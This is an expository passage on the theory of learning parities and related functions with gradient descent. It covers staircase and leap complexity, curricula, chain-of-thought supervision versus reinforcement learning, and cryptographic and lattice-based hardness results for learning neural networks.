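More data can make training worse when the number of steps is limited. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) compares Transformers with plain multilayer networks on parities of half the input bits. These parities are not sparse, and the number of candidates grows almost as fast as 2ⁿ for n input bits, so the experiments use short inputs, approaching the length at which training fails. A small Transformer trained on 8,000 examples for 10,000 steps did better than one twice as wide trained on 240,000 examples for 20,000 steps. The larger data set slowed training so much that even the training accuracy stayed low. Allowing more steps for larger data sets, so that each example came up 320 times on average, reduced the effect but did not remove it.

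Paren also flipped some labels and built inputs from several parities that differed in length and in how often they matched the label. A short parity that usually matches the label can then serve as a shortcut for a longer one that always does. Transformers were more robust to noise than the plain networks, which overfitted noisy labels more. But Transformers struggled to learn long parities, even very reliable ones with plenty of data, while the plain networks improved steadily on them as the data grew. Paren relates this to a stronger preference for simple functions in Transformers. The comparison can't isolate the effect of architecture, because the Transformers had about 35 times as many weights and used different step sizes and regularisation.

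### Comparison with Gaussian elimination

SGD is an inefficient way to find a sparse parity when the labels are clean. For 50 bits, Gaussian elimination needs about 60 examples and roughly 125,000 elementary steps, whether three bits are relevant or 25. The computation SGD needs grows by a factor of roughly n, the number of input bits, for each additional relevant bit.

Wrong labels remove most of this advantage. If 10 per cent of labels are wrong, a sample of 60 examples has no wrong labels about once in 550 attempts, so repeating elimination on new samples is still practical. At 49 per cent, the chance falls to about 3 in 10¹⁸, but the networks of Barak and colleagues still learned the three bits. Computer scientists conjecture that with noisy labels, every algorithm needs a number of steps that grows as n raised to a constant times k. If they are right, the exponent must grow in proportion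 to k for any method, as it does for SGD, although a better method could have a smaller constant.

When few bits are relevant, local search thus finds the same subset as a global search that checks every candidate of size k, and the computation required grows similarly. Local search needs no list of candidates and, in ordinary networks, does not need k in advance. The evidence that it stays near the limit is weaker for large inputs, because the measured exponents rose there and the matching theorem relies on a specially designed method.

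## Intermediate steps that make hard functions learnable

Sparse parity is expensive to learn because no smaller set of the relevant bits has any correlation with the label, so a network has to find all k of them together. Adding simpler terms to the target changes this. Take n random inputs, each +1 or −1, of which only three matter, and compare two targets:

- the product x₁x₂x₃, which is the parity of three bits
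- the sum x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

A learner that doesn't know which inputs matter has six times as many candidates to consider with the sum as with the product, because the order of the three inputs affects the sum. But the sum is far easier for gradient descent. A network that always outputs zero has a mean squared error of 3 on the sum. Predicting x₁ lowers the error to 2, adding x₁x₂ lowers it to 1, and adding x₁x₂x₃ lowers it to 0. With the product alone, the error starts at 1, and no predictor that uses only one or two of the three inputs can lower it.

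### How each term helps training find the next

The growth of the weights in a single hidden unit σ(w·x) shows the mechanism. Suppose σ is a smooth function, all the weights start at 0, and the network's output is still close to zero. Under the squared loss, the weight on input xᵢ then grows at a rate proportional to the average of y·xᵢ·σ′(w·x), where y is the label. While the weights are small, σ′(s) is about c₁ + c₂s + ½c₃s², where cᵣ is the r-th derivative of σ at zero. A product of different inputs averages to zero, so most terms vanish. The largest ones left are:

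| Weight | Growth rate for x₁x₂x₃ | Growth rate for x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ |
|---|---|---|
| w₁ | c₃w₂w₃ | c₁ |
| w₂ | c₃w₁w₃ | c₂w₁ |
| w₃ | c₃w₁w₂ | c₃w₁w₂ |

With the sum, w₁ starts growing immediately because x₁ correlates with the label. w₂ starts growing once w₁ is above zero, and w₃ starts once both w₁ and w₂ are above zero. At first, the three weights grow in proportion to t, t² and t⁴ respectively, where t is the training time. The weights on irrelevant inputs stay at zero.

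If the weights start at zero, all of the product's growth rates are zero and no weight changes. Real training starts from small random weights, typically around 1/√n. For n = 10,000 that is 0.01, so the product's growth rates are about 0.0001 × c₃, compared with c₁ for the first weight in the sum.

A learner that uses statistical queries gains in the same way. For the sum, it can query the label's correlation with each input to find x₁, then with each product x₁xᵢ, and then with each product x₁x₂xᵢ. With 100 inputs, this takes at most 300 queries, whereas for the product alone the learner may have to test all 161,700 triples. Unlike with parity, it helps here to base queries on earlier answers.

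Any function of ±1 inputs can be written as a weighted sum of such products in exactly one way, so this analysis is not limited to targets that look like staircases. The label that is +1 when three bits are all +1, and −1 otherwise, equals

¼(−3 + x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃)

It contains each input as its own term, so fifty simple queries were enough to learn a rule of this kind from 50 bits.

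### The merged-staircase property

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, turned this idea into a condition on the target function. A function has the merged-staircase property if its products can be ordered so that each adds at most one new input. The sum above has it, and so does x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄, because the first four terms introduce all the inputs. But x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ does not, because its second term adds two new inputs.

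They proved that the property is necessary for learning when the network has one wide hidden layer, SGD uses each example once, and the number of examples is a fixed multiple of n. If the target lacks the property, the test error stays above some positive constant. The proof follows the weights in the limit of large n, where those on the relevant inputs start at zero. For x₁ + x₁x₂x₃, w₂ and w₃ grow at rates proportional to w₂ + w₃, so both stay at zero.

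The property is nearly sufficient for learnability. The target x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₄ has the property but is not learnable in this setting. Swapping x₁ with x₂ and x₃ with x₄ leaves the target unchanged, so training gives x₁ and x₂ the same weight in every hidden unit. The network's output then correlates with x₂x₃ as much as with x₁x₃, although the target contains x₁x₃ and not x₂x₃. Abbe and colleagues proved that coefficients drawn at random from a continuous distribution avoid such exceptions with probability 1.

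The positive proof does not closely match ordinary practice. It trains the hidden layer first and the output weights afterwards. For general targets with P relevant inputs, it uses the activation function (1 + z)^L with L = 2^(8P), which is about 17 million for three inputs, although the argument extends to nearly all polynomials of that degree. For staircases like x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, any sufficiently smooth activation function works if its first few derivatives at zero are nonzero. The bound on the number of examples grows linearly with n but as e^(e^P) with P, which is about 5 × 10²³ for four relevant inputs.

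### Leap complexity

The merged-staircase property separates targets that take about n examples from those that take more, but it doesn't determine how many more. A second paper by Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, *SGD learning on neural networks* (2023), defines the leap of a target. The leap is the largest number of new inputs that any one of the target's products adds, when the products are ordered to make that number as small as possible. Targets with the merged-staircase property have leap 1, and a parity of k bits has leap k.

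If a target has leap L, SGD has to find L new inputs together at the hardest stage. The leap generalises the information exponent to several stages, and the estimate used for that exponent gives about n^(L−1) steps here. The predictions below ignore logarithms and constants.

| Target | Leap | Predicted steps | With n = 100 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | 1 | n | 100 | Proved for ±1 inputs, with the layers trained in turn |
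| x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ | 2 | n | 100 | Conjectured, with an extra log n |
| x₁x₂x₃ | 3 | n² | 10,000 | Proved for Gaussian inputs and modified SGD, otherwise conjectured |
| x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 3 | n² | 10,000 | Same |
| x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 6 | n⁵ | 10 billion | Same |

Adding the three-input term to the six-input product cuts the predicted number of steps by a factor of a million. Methods that fix their features in advance and train only the weights on them need on the order of n⁶ examples with or without the extra term.

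The general conjecture covers plain SGD on fully connected networks of any depth, for targets with a fixed number of relevant inputs and almost any coefficients. The proved version covers one hidden layer, Gaussian inputs and targets whose terms are nested like those in the table. It also changes the algorithm by training the layers in turn and pulling the first-layer weights back within set limits after each step. Abbe and colleagues consider these changes unnecessary in practice, since their experiments with ordinary SGD show the same behaviour.

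They also proved that a learner using correlational queries needs at least on the order of n^L queries for ±1 inputs, which fits the conjecture, but their lower bound for Gaussian inputs is only on the order of n^(L/2). These bounds apply to noisy gradient descent on the population loss, not to plain SGD. A later result by Barzilai and Shamir partly fills this gap, because it applies to plain SGD and covers products of several hidden directions.

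In one experiment, a network with 300 hidden units was trained on 100 inputs, with both layers trained together. The target was x₁ plus the products of the first 5, 9 and 14 inputs, and the network learned these terms one after another. After a first drop at about n steps, the error stayed flat between drops for roughly the predicted n³, n³ and n⁴ steps. Each plateau is a saddle point, where the network has fitted the terms found so far and the gradient towards the next inputs is still weak.

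Like the information exponent, the leap applies to SGD that uses each example once. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?*, use a different exponent for methods that can reuse examples.

### Biased inputs and curricula

When the target has no intermediate steps, changing the inputs can create them. Suppose each bit is +1 more often than −1, so that its average is μ rather than 0. Write each bit as xᵢ = μ + tᵢ, where tᵢ averages to zero. The three-bit parity becomes

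x₁x₂x₃ = μ³ + μ²(t₁ + t₂ + t₃) + μ(t₁t₂ + t₁t₃ + t₂t₃) + t₁t₂t₃

which is a staircase in the new variables. The same function thus has leap 3 on uniform inputs and contains all the lower steps on biased ones.

The relevant bits now correlate with the label. For a parity of k bits, the average of y·xᵢ is μ^(k−1) if xᵢ is relevant, because xᵢ cancels out of the product, and μ^(k+1) if it is not. With μ = 0.8, meaning 90 per cent of bits are +1, and k = 6, these averages are 0.33 and 0.21. A few hundred examples are enough to tell relevant bits from irrelevant ones. On uniform inputs both averages are zero, so they don't help find the right six bits among the 1.2 billion possible subsets of 100.

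Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi (2023), in *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs*, asked whether the order of the examples matters when the data set stays the same. A small fraction ρ of their strings are biased towards +1, with mean μ per bit, and the rest are uniform. The curriculum selects the strings with few −1s, which takes no knowledge of the target. With n = 100 and μ = 0.8, biased strings have about 10 −1s and uniform ones about 50, and the cut-off is 30. Training first adjusts the hidden layer, whose weights start at zero, on the selected strings alone, and then adjusts the output weights on all the data.

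With this curriculum, a network with one hidden ReLU layer learns any parity over a fixed number of bits in about n steps. On the same examples without this ordering, noisy SGD on any network of size about n provably needs at least about n² steps for parities of six or more bits if ρ is below n^(−4).

The difference is only a factor of n, though, and the regime is extreme. With n = 100, one string in 100 million would be biased. The lower bound assumes batches of around 10¹⁶ examples and noise in the gradient, and there is no matching proof for plain SGD. The paper's experiments show an advantage for curricula under more ordinary conditions.

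Mixing easy and hard strings in every batch can also help a network learn the hard ones, without any ordering. Zhou and Riis trained a small LSTM on such mixtures, with lengths from 20 to 100, and repeated each experiment ten times. Fewer runs succeeded as the strings got longer, and at length 100, learning suffered when more than 5 per cent of the labels were wrong.

### Supervising the intermediate results

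Another way to supply the steps is to give the network the correct intermediate results as well as the final label. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, analysed this for parities of k out of n bits, where k is a power of two. They split the parity into a binary tree that multiplies the relevant bits in pairs, then multiplies those products in pairs, and so on up to the answer. A chain of thought is a sequence of intermediate results that a model writes out before its answer, and here it consists of the k − 1 products in the tree.

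Their model is a one-layer Transformer. To produce each new entry in the chain, it takes a weighted average of the earlier entries and applies a fixed function φ with φ(0) = −1 and φ(1) = φ(−1) = 1. If the average weights two bits a and b equally and ignores the other entries, φ returns their product, because (a + b)/2 is 0 when they differ and ±1 when they agree. The network therefore only has to learn which earlier entries to combine at each step, not how to multiply them.

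With 64 input bits and 32 relevant ones, there are 1.8 × 10¹⁸ possible subsets, but each of the 31 steps chooses one pair from at most 4,371. Kim and Suzuki proved three results:

- If the loss covers only the final answer, the hardness of parity for inexact gradients carries over from the population loss to the loss on a finite sample.
- If the loss covers every intermediate result and training uses teacher forcing, which means giving the model the correct earlier entries at each step, a single gradient update is enough.
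- Without teacher forcing, the model has to build on its own earlier entries. A logarithmic number of updates is then enough, provided that extra copies of the data let training filter out steps that rest on unreliable entries.

*How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (2025) gives a second proof that *teacher forcing* works, here for the parity of a whole string. It also reports that a Transformer trained on an easier task, deciding whether a string starts and ends with the same letter, can compute parity with no further training if it repeatedly takes its own answer as input.

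Whoever writes the correct chains must already know which bits to multiply, and the chains give the network this information. These results therefore do not show gradient descent discovering a hidden parity. For 32 relevant bits, the learner receives 31 labels per example instead of one, and each label is the parity of two entries. This helps only when people already know a procedure and want a network to learn it.

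### Rewards for steps or for answers

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model by rewarding its own outputs instead of giving it correct examples to copy. Lyu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently*, compared it with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the same kind of one-layer Transformer and binary tree. Besides parity, they considered two other functions, one that tests whether all k relevant bits are +1 and one that tests whether at least one is. In their RL method, policy gradient, the model samples each entry of the chain, and training raises the probability of samples that earn a high reward.

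The timing of useful feedback matters more than the choice between the two methods. Suppose four bits are relevant, so the chain has two levels, and the model initially guesses the first level at random. Supervised training without teacher forcing compares the second level with the true answer, x₁x₂x₃x₄. The guesses are uncorrelated with this answer, so the comparison gives no information about how to combine them. A process reward instead checks whether the second level is the product of the two guesses the model made, which is a meaningful test even when both guesses are wrong.

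| Training | What each step is compared with | Updates needed |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, with teacher forcing | True result, given true earlier steps | One for the whole chain |
| Reinforcement learning, process reward | Correct result given the model's own earlier steps | One for the whole chain |
| Supervised, without teacher forcing | True result, given the model's own earlier steps | One per level, so five for 32 bits |
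| Reinforcement learning, final reward only | Only the answer | Little usable signal for parity |

The last row is the original difficulty again, since a chain that uses the wrong bits still gives the right parity half the time.

Lyu and colleagues simplify the problem a good deal by building in the rule for combining two bits, as Kim and Suzuki do, and by using a mask to restrict each level to the results of the level below. They call the masked model "pretrained", but they impose its structure by hand. Process rewards also need someone who can check each step, as correct chains do.

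Training on easier versions of the task can replace step-by-step rewards. *Provable Sample Efficiency of Curriculum Post-Training for Transformer Reasoning* (Bu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that can already carry out each step but picks each next input uniformly at random from those allowed. With n inputs, its chance of producing the whole correct chain for a parity of k bits falls as n^(−(k+1)). For 50 inputs and five relevant bits, that is roughly one attempt in 16 billion, so the model almost never earns a reward for a complete chain.

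A curriculum starts with shorter chains and lengthens them, or starts with most of the correct chain as a hint and shortens the hint. Each stage is then only about n times harder than what the model can already do. The amount of training adds up over the stages instead of multiplying, so it grows polynomially with the chain's length rather than exponentially. But the shorter tasks have to be the first parts of the same hidden chain, so the curriculum's designer again needs to know something about the solution.

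### Does the theory predict which tasks are learnable?

For synthetic targets, we can compute the leap from the formula before training starts, and experiments show plateaus where the theory predicts them. The theory also predicts that gradient descent fails to learn x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₄ even though this target has all its intermediate steps, a failure that would be hard to guess.

Even for synthetic targets, the leap can make a function look easier to learn than it is. Like the information exponent, it ignores the size of the terms. The function that tests whether 20 bits are all +1 has leap 1, but the coefficient of each single bit is about 2 in a million, and a million random strings contain about one positive example. The leap also reflects only the difficulty of finding the relevant inputs, not of combining them. Abbe and colleagues describe a target that adds a large parity to the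 sum x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ + … over the relevant inputs. The sum reveals every relevant input and its place in the order, so the leap is 1, but the network may still be unable to learn the parity over inputs it has already found. Theorems that assume a fixed number of relevant inputs do not address this problem.

In practical tasks, it is hard to know which variables to count. The definition assumes independent inputs with a simple distribution, but pixels and words are not independent. The paper lists extending the definition to other distributions as an open problem. The distribution matters because biased inputs turn a parity of any size into a staircase. Someone who chooses the variables after training has succeeded can nearly always find some steps.

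There are still reasons to expect real targets to have this structure. A product with no lower-order terms requires many correlations to be exactly zero, and most changes to the target or the inputs would make some of them nonzero. Abbe and Sandon's example of outdoor scenes and blue pixels suggests that labels people care about correlate with crude features of the input. Written explanations and worked solutions also contain intermediate results, which language models can learn from directly.

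The most common argument that real tasks have these steps is that deep learning works, and could not work on functions without them. This is a reasonable inference about tasks on which training succeeded, but it is weak support for claims about tasks nobody has tried. It also doesn't show that staircases are the reason, since other structure could make a target learnable. The 2023 paper describes hierarchical structure in data only as "commonly conjectured", and its experiments use synthetic targets. Stronger evidence would come from estimating the low-order correlations in a real data set, then using them to predict the order in which a network learns its features and how long each takes. The tasks would have to include some on which training fails.

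The results on chains of thought are closer to practice, but some of the evidence for them predates them. Kim and Suzuki's theorem explains an earlier finding, which they cite, that language models learn difficult reasoning better from supervision of the process than of the outcome. Lyu and colleagues' analysis offers a cleaner test. If it carries over to large models, they should learn a chain in much the same way from reinforcement learning as from supervised training whenever both give useful feedback on every step.

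## Functions that no efficient algorithm is believed to learn

Gradient descent fails to learn a hidden parity without intermediate steps, but Gaussian elimination finds it quickly when the labels are correct, so the failure reflects a weakness of gradient descent. Cryptographers believe that no efficient algorithm can learn certain other functions that small networks can compute. If they are right, failing to learn one of these functions is not evidence against gradient descent, because no practical method would do better.

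### From learning to code-breaking

Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant gave the basic argument in a 1994 paper. Its simplest modern form uses a family of pseudorandom functions, with one function for each secret key. Anyone with the key can compute the function quickly, but without the key no efficient algorithm can tell a randomly chosen member of the family from a function whose outputs are chosen by coin flips. Cryptographers can build such a family from any one-way function, meaning one that is easy to compute but infeasible to invert.

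1. Pick a key at random and use its function to label random n-bit strings. Some network of polynomial size computes these labels, because networks can imitate any efficient computation.
2. Suppose that an efficient algorithm learns every network of this size to 90 per cent accuracy. Train it on some of the strings and test it on 1,000 others. It gets about 900 right.
3. Now replace all the labels with coin flips. The labels of the test strings are unrelated to anything the learner has seen, so it gets about 500 right. Its chance of reaching 600 is less than one in a billion.
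4. The test score therefore distinguishes the pseudorandom function from coin flips, which contradicts the assumption that no efficient algorithm can.

The argument applies to any efficient learner, however it works and whatever kind of predictor it returns. Goel, Kakade and colleagues (2022) state in *Recurrent Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Succinct Learning Algorithms* that if one-way functions exist, no efficient learner can always match the best network of polynomial size. The obstacle is computation, not a lack of data. With a 128-bit key, about 140 examples should be enough to single out the right key, but an exhaustive search would have to go through about 3 × 10³⁸ keys.

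According to *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning* (Daniely and Vardi, 2021), Kearns and Valiant showed that learning finite automata is at least as hard as breaking the RSA cryptosystem, factoring certain products of two primes, or recognising which numbers are squares modulo such a product. A finite automaton reads a string one symbol at a time and stores only which of a fixed number of states it is in. Recurrent networks of similar size can imitate finite automata, so the result also applies to these networks.

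*Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (Chen, Gollakota and colleagues, 2022) proves that no efficient algorithm can learn ReLU networks above a certain constant depth, even if it can request the network's output on any input, as an attacker trying to copy a commercial model might. The proof assumes either that Learning with Errors is hard or that the Diffie–Hellman problem, a standard number-theoretic problem in cryptography, is hard. With the same access, an efficient algorithm can learn any network with one hidden ReLU layer.

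### Shallower networks and more ordinary inputs

Networks that compute pseudorandom functions can be deep and complicated. To prove hardness for simpler networks, Daniely and Vardi use pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short random string, the seed, into a longer string that no efficient algorithm can tell from coin flips. In a design by Oded Goldreich, a public wiring diagram assigns k seed bits to each output bit, and one fixed rule computes each output bit from its k seed bits. The generator is local if k stays constant as the seed grows. Daniely and Vardi assume that for every constant s, some local generator stretches n bits to nˢ.

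A leading candidate for the rule adds the parity of some of the k bits to the majority vote of the others, modulo 2. Parity alone would be insecure, because each output bit would be a linear equation in the seed and Gaussian elimination would solve the system. Majority alone would also be insecure, because each output bit would correlate with the seed bits it depends on. Applebaum and Lovett conjectured that the combination is secure when the parity covers at least 5s bits and the majority more than 36s. To stretch 10,000 bits to 100 million, each output bit would depend on 83 seed bits. *Computational Complexity of Learning Neural Networks* (2023), which relies on the same general assumption, describes this candidate as secure against all known attacks.

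In the learning problem, the wiring is the input and the seed is hidden. Each input lists k positions in the seed, and its label is the output of the fixed rule on the bits at those positions. The learner has to predict the labels of new lists. A good learner predicts the labels well if they came from the generator, but gets half of them wrong on average if they were coin flips. It could therefore tell the two cases apart, which would break the generator.

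A small network can compute the labels. Daniely and Vardi encode a list of k positions as k blocks of n bits, where block j is all ones except for a 0 at the j-th position in the list. For each pattern of k seed bits that makes the rule output 1, one hidden unit tests whether the seed bits at the listed positions match the pattern, by checking that no block j has its 0 at a position where the seed bit differs from the pattern's j-th bit. There are at most 2ᵏ patterns and k is constant, so one hidden layer whose width does not grow with n is enough.

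Learning networks with one hidden layer is therefore hard for some input distributions even if the number of hidden units grows extremely slowly. For a constant number m of units, the specific candidate and the conjecture by Applebaum and Lovett imply that learning takes time at least about n^(m/21), which is n¹⁰ for 210 units.

The encoded lists are very unusual inputs. Daniely and Vardi also prove hardness for uniformly random strings and for independent Gaussian inputs, using networks with two hidden layers and a further ReLU on the output. The Gaussian case takes some care. The sign of a Gaussian number is a random bit, but a ReLU network is continuous and can't compute signs exactly. Their network uses a steep ramp instead, together with a detector whose value is at least 1 whenever some input falls on the ramp. If f is the hard function, with values between 0 and 1, the output is

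ReLU(f(bits read from the ramps) − detector)

The output is 0 whenever the ramps might have misread a bit. Anyone with labelled bit strings for f can turn them into labelled Gaussian inputs. They replace each bit with a number of random size, positive for a 1 and negative for a 0, then get the new label by subtracting the detector's value from the old one and applying the ReLU. This doesn't require knowing f, because the detector does not depend on it. An efficient learner for the Gaussian networks would therefore also learn f.

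Chen and colleagues removed the need for the output ReLU, which they count as a third hidden layer. Their hard functions come from Learning with Rounding. The input x and the secret w are lists of whole numbers modulo q, and the label is w·x modulo q, rounded to one of p evenly spaced values, with p smaller than q. Rounding hides information as random errors do in Learning with Errors, but the labels are still an exact function of the input. Cryptographers conjecture that this problem is as hard as the worst cases of certain lattice problems, although the known proofs cover only attackers who see a limited number of examples. Chen and colleagues also assume that the problem is hard even for algorithms that take slightly longer than polynomial time.

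Chen and colleagues obtained a second result, which needs no cryptographic assumption, by starting from parities instead. For networks with two hidden layers, exact labels and Gaussian inputs, any statistical-query learner needs either more than polynomially many queries or a tolerance smaller than any inverse polynomial. The result was surprising because Vempala and Wilmes had shown that a few general queries can identify a real-valued function if any two functions in its class almost never take the same value. Their method doesn't apply to the networks that Chen and colleagues built, because any two of these networks agree on a sizeable fraction of inputs.

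Real data such as photographs may lie close to a low-dimensional curved surface in the space of possible inputs. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) adapts the argument based on local generators to networks with one hidden layer and inputs drawn from such a surface.

### Periodic targets, with and without noise

Gradient methods fail to learn periodic functions of one hidden direction because the oscillations cancel in the average. Song, Zadik and Bruna (2021), in *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons*, asked whether other algorithms do better. Their target function is cos(2πγ w·x), where x has d independent Gaussian coordinates, w is a hidden unit vector, and the frequency γ is at least 2√d. An adversary may add an error of size at most β to each label.

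They prove that if β shrinks no faster than an inverse polynomial in d, an efficient algorithm that predicts even slightly better than a constant guess would give an efficient quantum algorithm for a lattice problem. A lattice is the set of all whole-number combinations of d given vectors. The problem is to estimate the length of the lattice's shortest non-zero vector to within a factor polynomial in d. The best method known, the LLL algorithm of 1982, guarantees only a factor exponential in d.

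The link to the lattice problem is a continuous version of Learning with Errors, in which the label is γ w·x plus a small random error, modulo 1. The cosine of 2π times this label is cos(2πγ w·x) with a small error, because the modulo step changes the label only by a whole number, which does not affect the cosine. If the original labels were unrelated to x, so are the new ones, and no learner can do better than predicting a constant. A learner that succeeds on the cosine examples would therefore distinguish the two cases, which earlier work had proved to be as hard as the lattice problem.

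The result depends on noise in the labels. When the labels are almost exact, Song and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that needs only d + 1 examples. A cosine label gives the distance from γ w·x to the nearest whole number, but not which whole number that is or whether the value lies above or below it. Any d + 1 vectors in d dimensions satisfy an equation λ₁x₁ + … + λ_(d+1)x_(d+1) = 0, and the learner can compute the λs. The values γ w·xᵢ satisfy the same equation. Writing each value as a whole number plus or minus its distance gives an equation in known real numbers, whose unknown coefficients are the signs and whole numbers. The LLL algorithm finds these coefficients, and solving a linear system then gives w.

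The theorem requires label errors no larger than e^(−(d log d)³). With only ten input coordinates, the labels must be correct to about 5,300 decimal places, whereas standard double-precision numbers have about 16. The method also uses each example individually, so it is not a statistical-query algorithm.

| Size of the errors in the labels | What is possible for the cosine target |
|---|---|
| 1 or more | Nothing, since an adversary can make every label 0 |
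| A small constant | Exponential-time search finds w from about d log(γ/β) examples |
| One over a polynomial in d | No efficient algorithm, if the lattice problem is hard |
| e^(−√d), for example | Song and colleagues conjecture that it is still hard |
| At most e^(−(d log d)³) | The LLL method finds w efficiently |

As with clean parity, gradient methods fail to learn the cosine target from exact labels, but an exact algebraic method succeeds. When the labels have small errors, for example one part in a million, and d is large, every known efficient method fails.

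*On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Li, Zadik and Zampetakis, 2024) extended the result to ordinary random errors and ReLU networks. The proof adds enough Gaussian noise to hide the irregular errors left over from the reduction. It also replaces the cosine with a zigzag, which one hidden ReLU layer can reproduce exactly over any bounded range, much as it does for parity. The width only has to grow slightly faster than √(d log d), which is about 300 for d = 10,000.

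Earlier efficient algorithms for learning networks with one hidden layer and Gaussian inputs needed conditions on the weights, commonly that no unit's weight vector is a linear combination of the others. In the hard networks of Li and colleagues, every hidden unit's weight vector lies along the same direction w, which violates this condition as badly as possible. Their theorem implies that every efficient algorithm needs some condition of this kind when the labels contain small random errors.

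| Assumption | Networks | Inputs | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-way functions exist (Kearns and Valiant) | Polynomial size, no limit on depth | Random bit strings | Exact |
| Diffie–Hellman or Learning with Errors is hard (Chen and colleagues) | ReLU, some constant depth | Gaussian test inputs, any queries | Exact |
| Secure local generators exist (Daniely and Vardi) | One hidden layer, slowly growing width | Specially encoded bit strings | Exact |
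| Secure local generators exist (Daniely and Vardi) | Two hidden layers and an output ReLU | Gaussian | Exact |
| Learning with Rounding is hard (Chen and colleagues) | Two hidden layers | Gaussian | Exact |
| Learning with Rounding is hard (Chen and colleagues) | One hidden layer | Uniform bit strings | Exact |
| Lattice problems are hard (Song and colleagues) | One cosine unit | Gaussian | Small adversarial errors |
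| Lattice problems are hard (Li and colleagues) | One hidden layer | Gaussian | Small random errors |
| None, but only statistical-query learners (Chen and colleagues) | Two hidden layers | Gaussian | Exact |

Each row means that no efficient algorithm learns every network of that type, though most such networks could still be easy to learn. In *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps*, Defilippis, Krzakala and colleagues (2026) describe the hard targets in models with a few hidden directions as usually fine-tuned, so that a small change makes them easier. They give parity-like functions as the main exception. But Daniely and Vardi proved in 2020 that networks with one hidden layer are hard to learn even when their weights come from certain natural random distributions, assuming that a standard problem about random logical formulas is hard. Their result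 allows arbitrary input distributions.

### Parity with noisy labels

Parity itself appears to become hard for every algorithm once some labels are wrong. Suppose that each label is wrong with probability 1/4. Gaussian elimination adds examples together, and the sum of two labels is correct only if both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 9/16 + 1/16, or 62.5 per cent. Blum and colleagues give the general formula. If each label is wrong with probability η, the sum of s labels is correct with probability

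½ + ½(1 − 2η)ˢ

With 100 bits, elimination typically combines around 50 examples to determine whether each bit is in the subset. At η = 1/4, the result's probability of being correct exceeds one half by about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is too small to be useful in practice.

Blum and colleagues reduce the damage by combining far fewer examples, which they can do only by collecting far more of them. For 100 bits in four blocks of 25, the method goes as follows:

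1. Draw about 134 million examples, which is four times the number of possible 25-bit blocks.
2. Group the examples by their last block. In each group, add one example to all the others and then discard it. The last block of every sum is now zero.
3. Do the same for the third block and then the second. At least 34 million strings remain. Each is a sum of eight examples and is zero outside the first block.
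4. Look for the string 1000…0, which turns up about 63 per cent of the time. Its label says whether the first bit is relevant.

Because the label is a sum of eight labels, it is correct 50.2 per cent of the time, so a majority vote over about a million repetitions gives a reliable answer. Shifting the strings and repeating the procedure gives the other bits. This takes roughly 10¹⁴ examples per bit, far fewer than the 10³⁰ candidate subsets that brute force would have to check.

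In general, the method's running time and number of examples are both 2^(O(n/log n)), which Blum and colleagues call a small improvement over brute force. But if the hidden subset lies within the first log n × log log n bits, the method takes polynomial time despite the noise. No efficient statistical-query learner can find such a subset, because there are too many uncorrelated candidates. So a method that combines individual examples can outperform any learner restricted to averages even when labels are noisy, though only for rather short parities. Cryptographers assume that no efficient algorithm exists for longer ones, and Abbe and Boix-Adserà rely on this assumption for their result about sums modulo 8.

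### NP-hardness of fitting a training set

Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved a different and better-known hardness result in the late 1980s. Their network has two hidden units and one output unit, each of which outputs 1 if its weighted input passes a threshold and 0 otherwise. They proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any weights make this network classify every example in a given labelled list correctly. People sometimes cite this theorem as the reason training neural networks is hard.

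The theorem that fitting a tiny network is hard has little to do with the failures on parity or cryptographic functions. It concerns worst-case training sets, and its proof uses examples that encode another hard problem. Random examples might be much easier to fit. The theorem also requires the answer to be a network of the same tiny size. Because it covers only fitting, it doesn't limit how well some other predictor does on new inputs.

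In the cryptographic results, the secret is random, the inputs usually come from a simple distribution, and the learner may return any predictor. Daniely and Vardi explain that allowing any predictor makes it very difficult to derive such results from NP-hardness. Reductions from NP-hard problems usually read the solution off the learned weights, and an arbitrary predictor need not reveal it. Daniely and Vardi think it would probably take a dramatic breakthrough in complexity theory to base the hardness of learning on standard complexity assumptions alone.

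Lattice assumptions narrow the gap somewhat. Song and colleagues point out that their result needs the lattice problem to be hard only for some lattices, whereas local generators must be hard to break on average. But nobody has proved that the lattice problem is NP-hard at the approximation factors these proofs use.

### If the assumptions failed

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP. If P = NP and the algorithm were practical, none of the cryptographic results would apply any longer. A learner could then find a small network that fits the examples, which guarantees good predictions if there are enough of them. For a network with 1,000 weights of 32 bits each, about 2.2 million examples would ensure an error below 1 per cent, since any given network with a larger error would almost certainly have failed on some of them.

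An efficient algorithm for the lattice problems would remove the support for the results on noisy periodic targets and for those based on Learning with Errors or Learning with Rounding, but not for those based on local generators. A large quantum computer could factor numbers efficiently, so the results of Kearns and Valiant based on RSA and factoring do not rule out quantum learners, but the lattice assumptions explicitly cover quantum algorithms.

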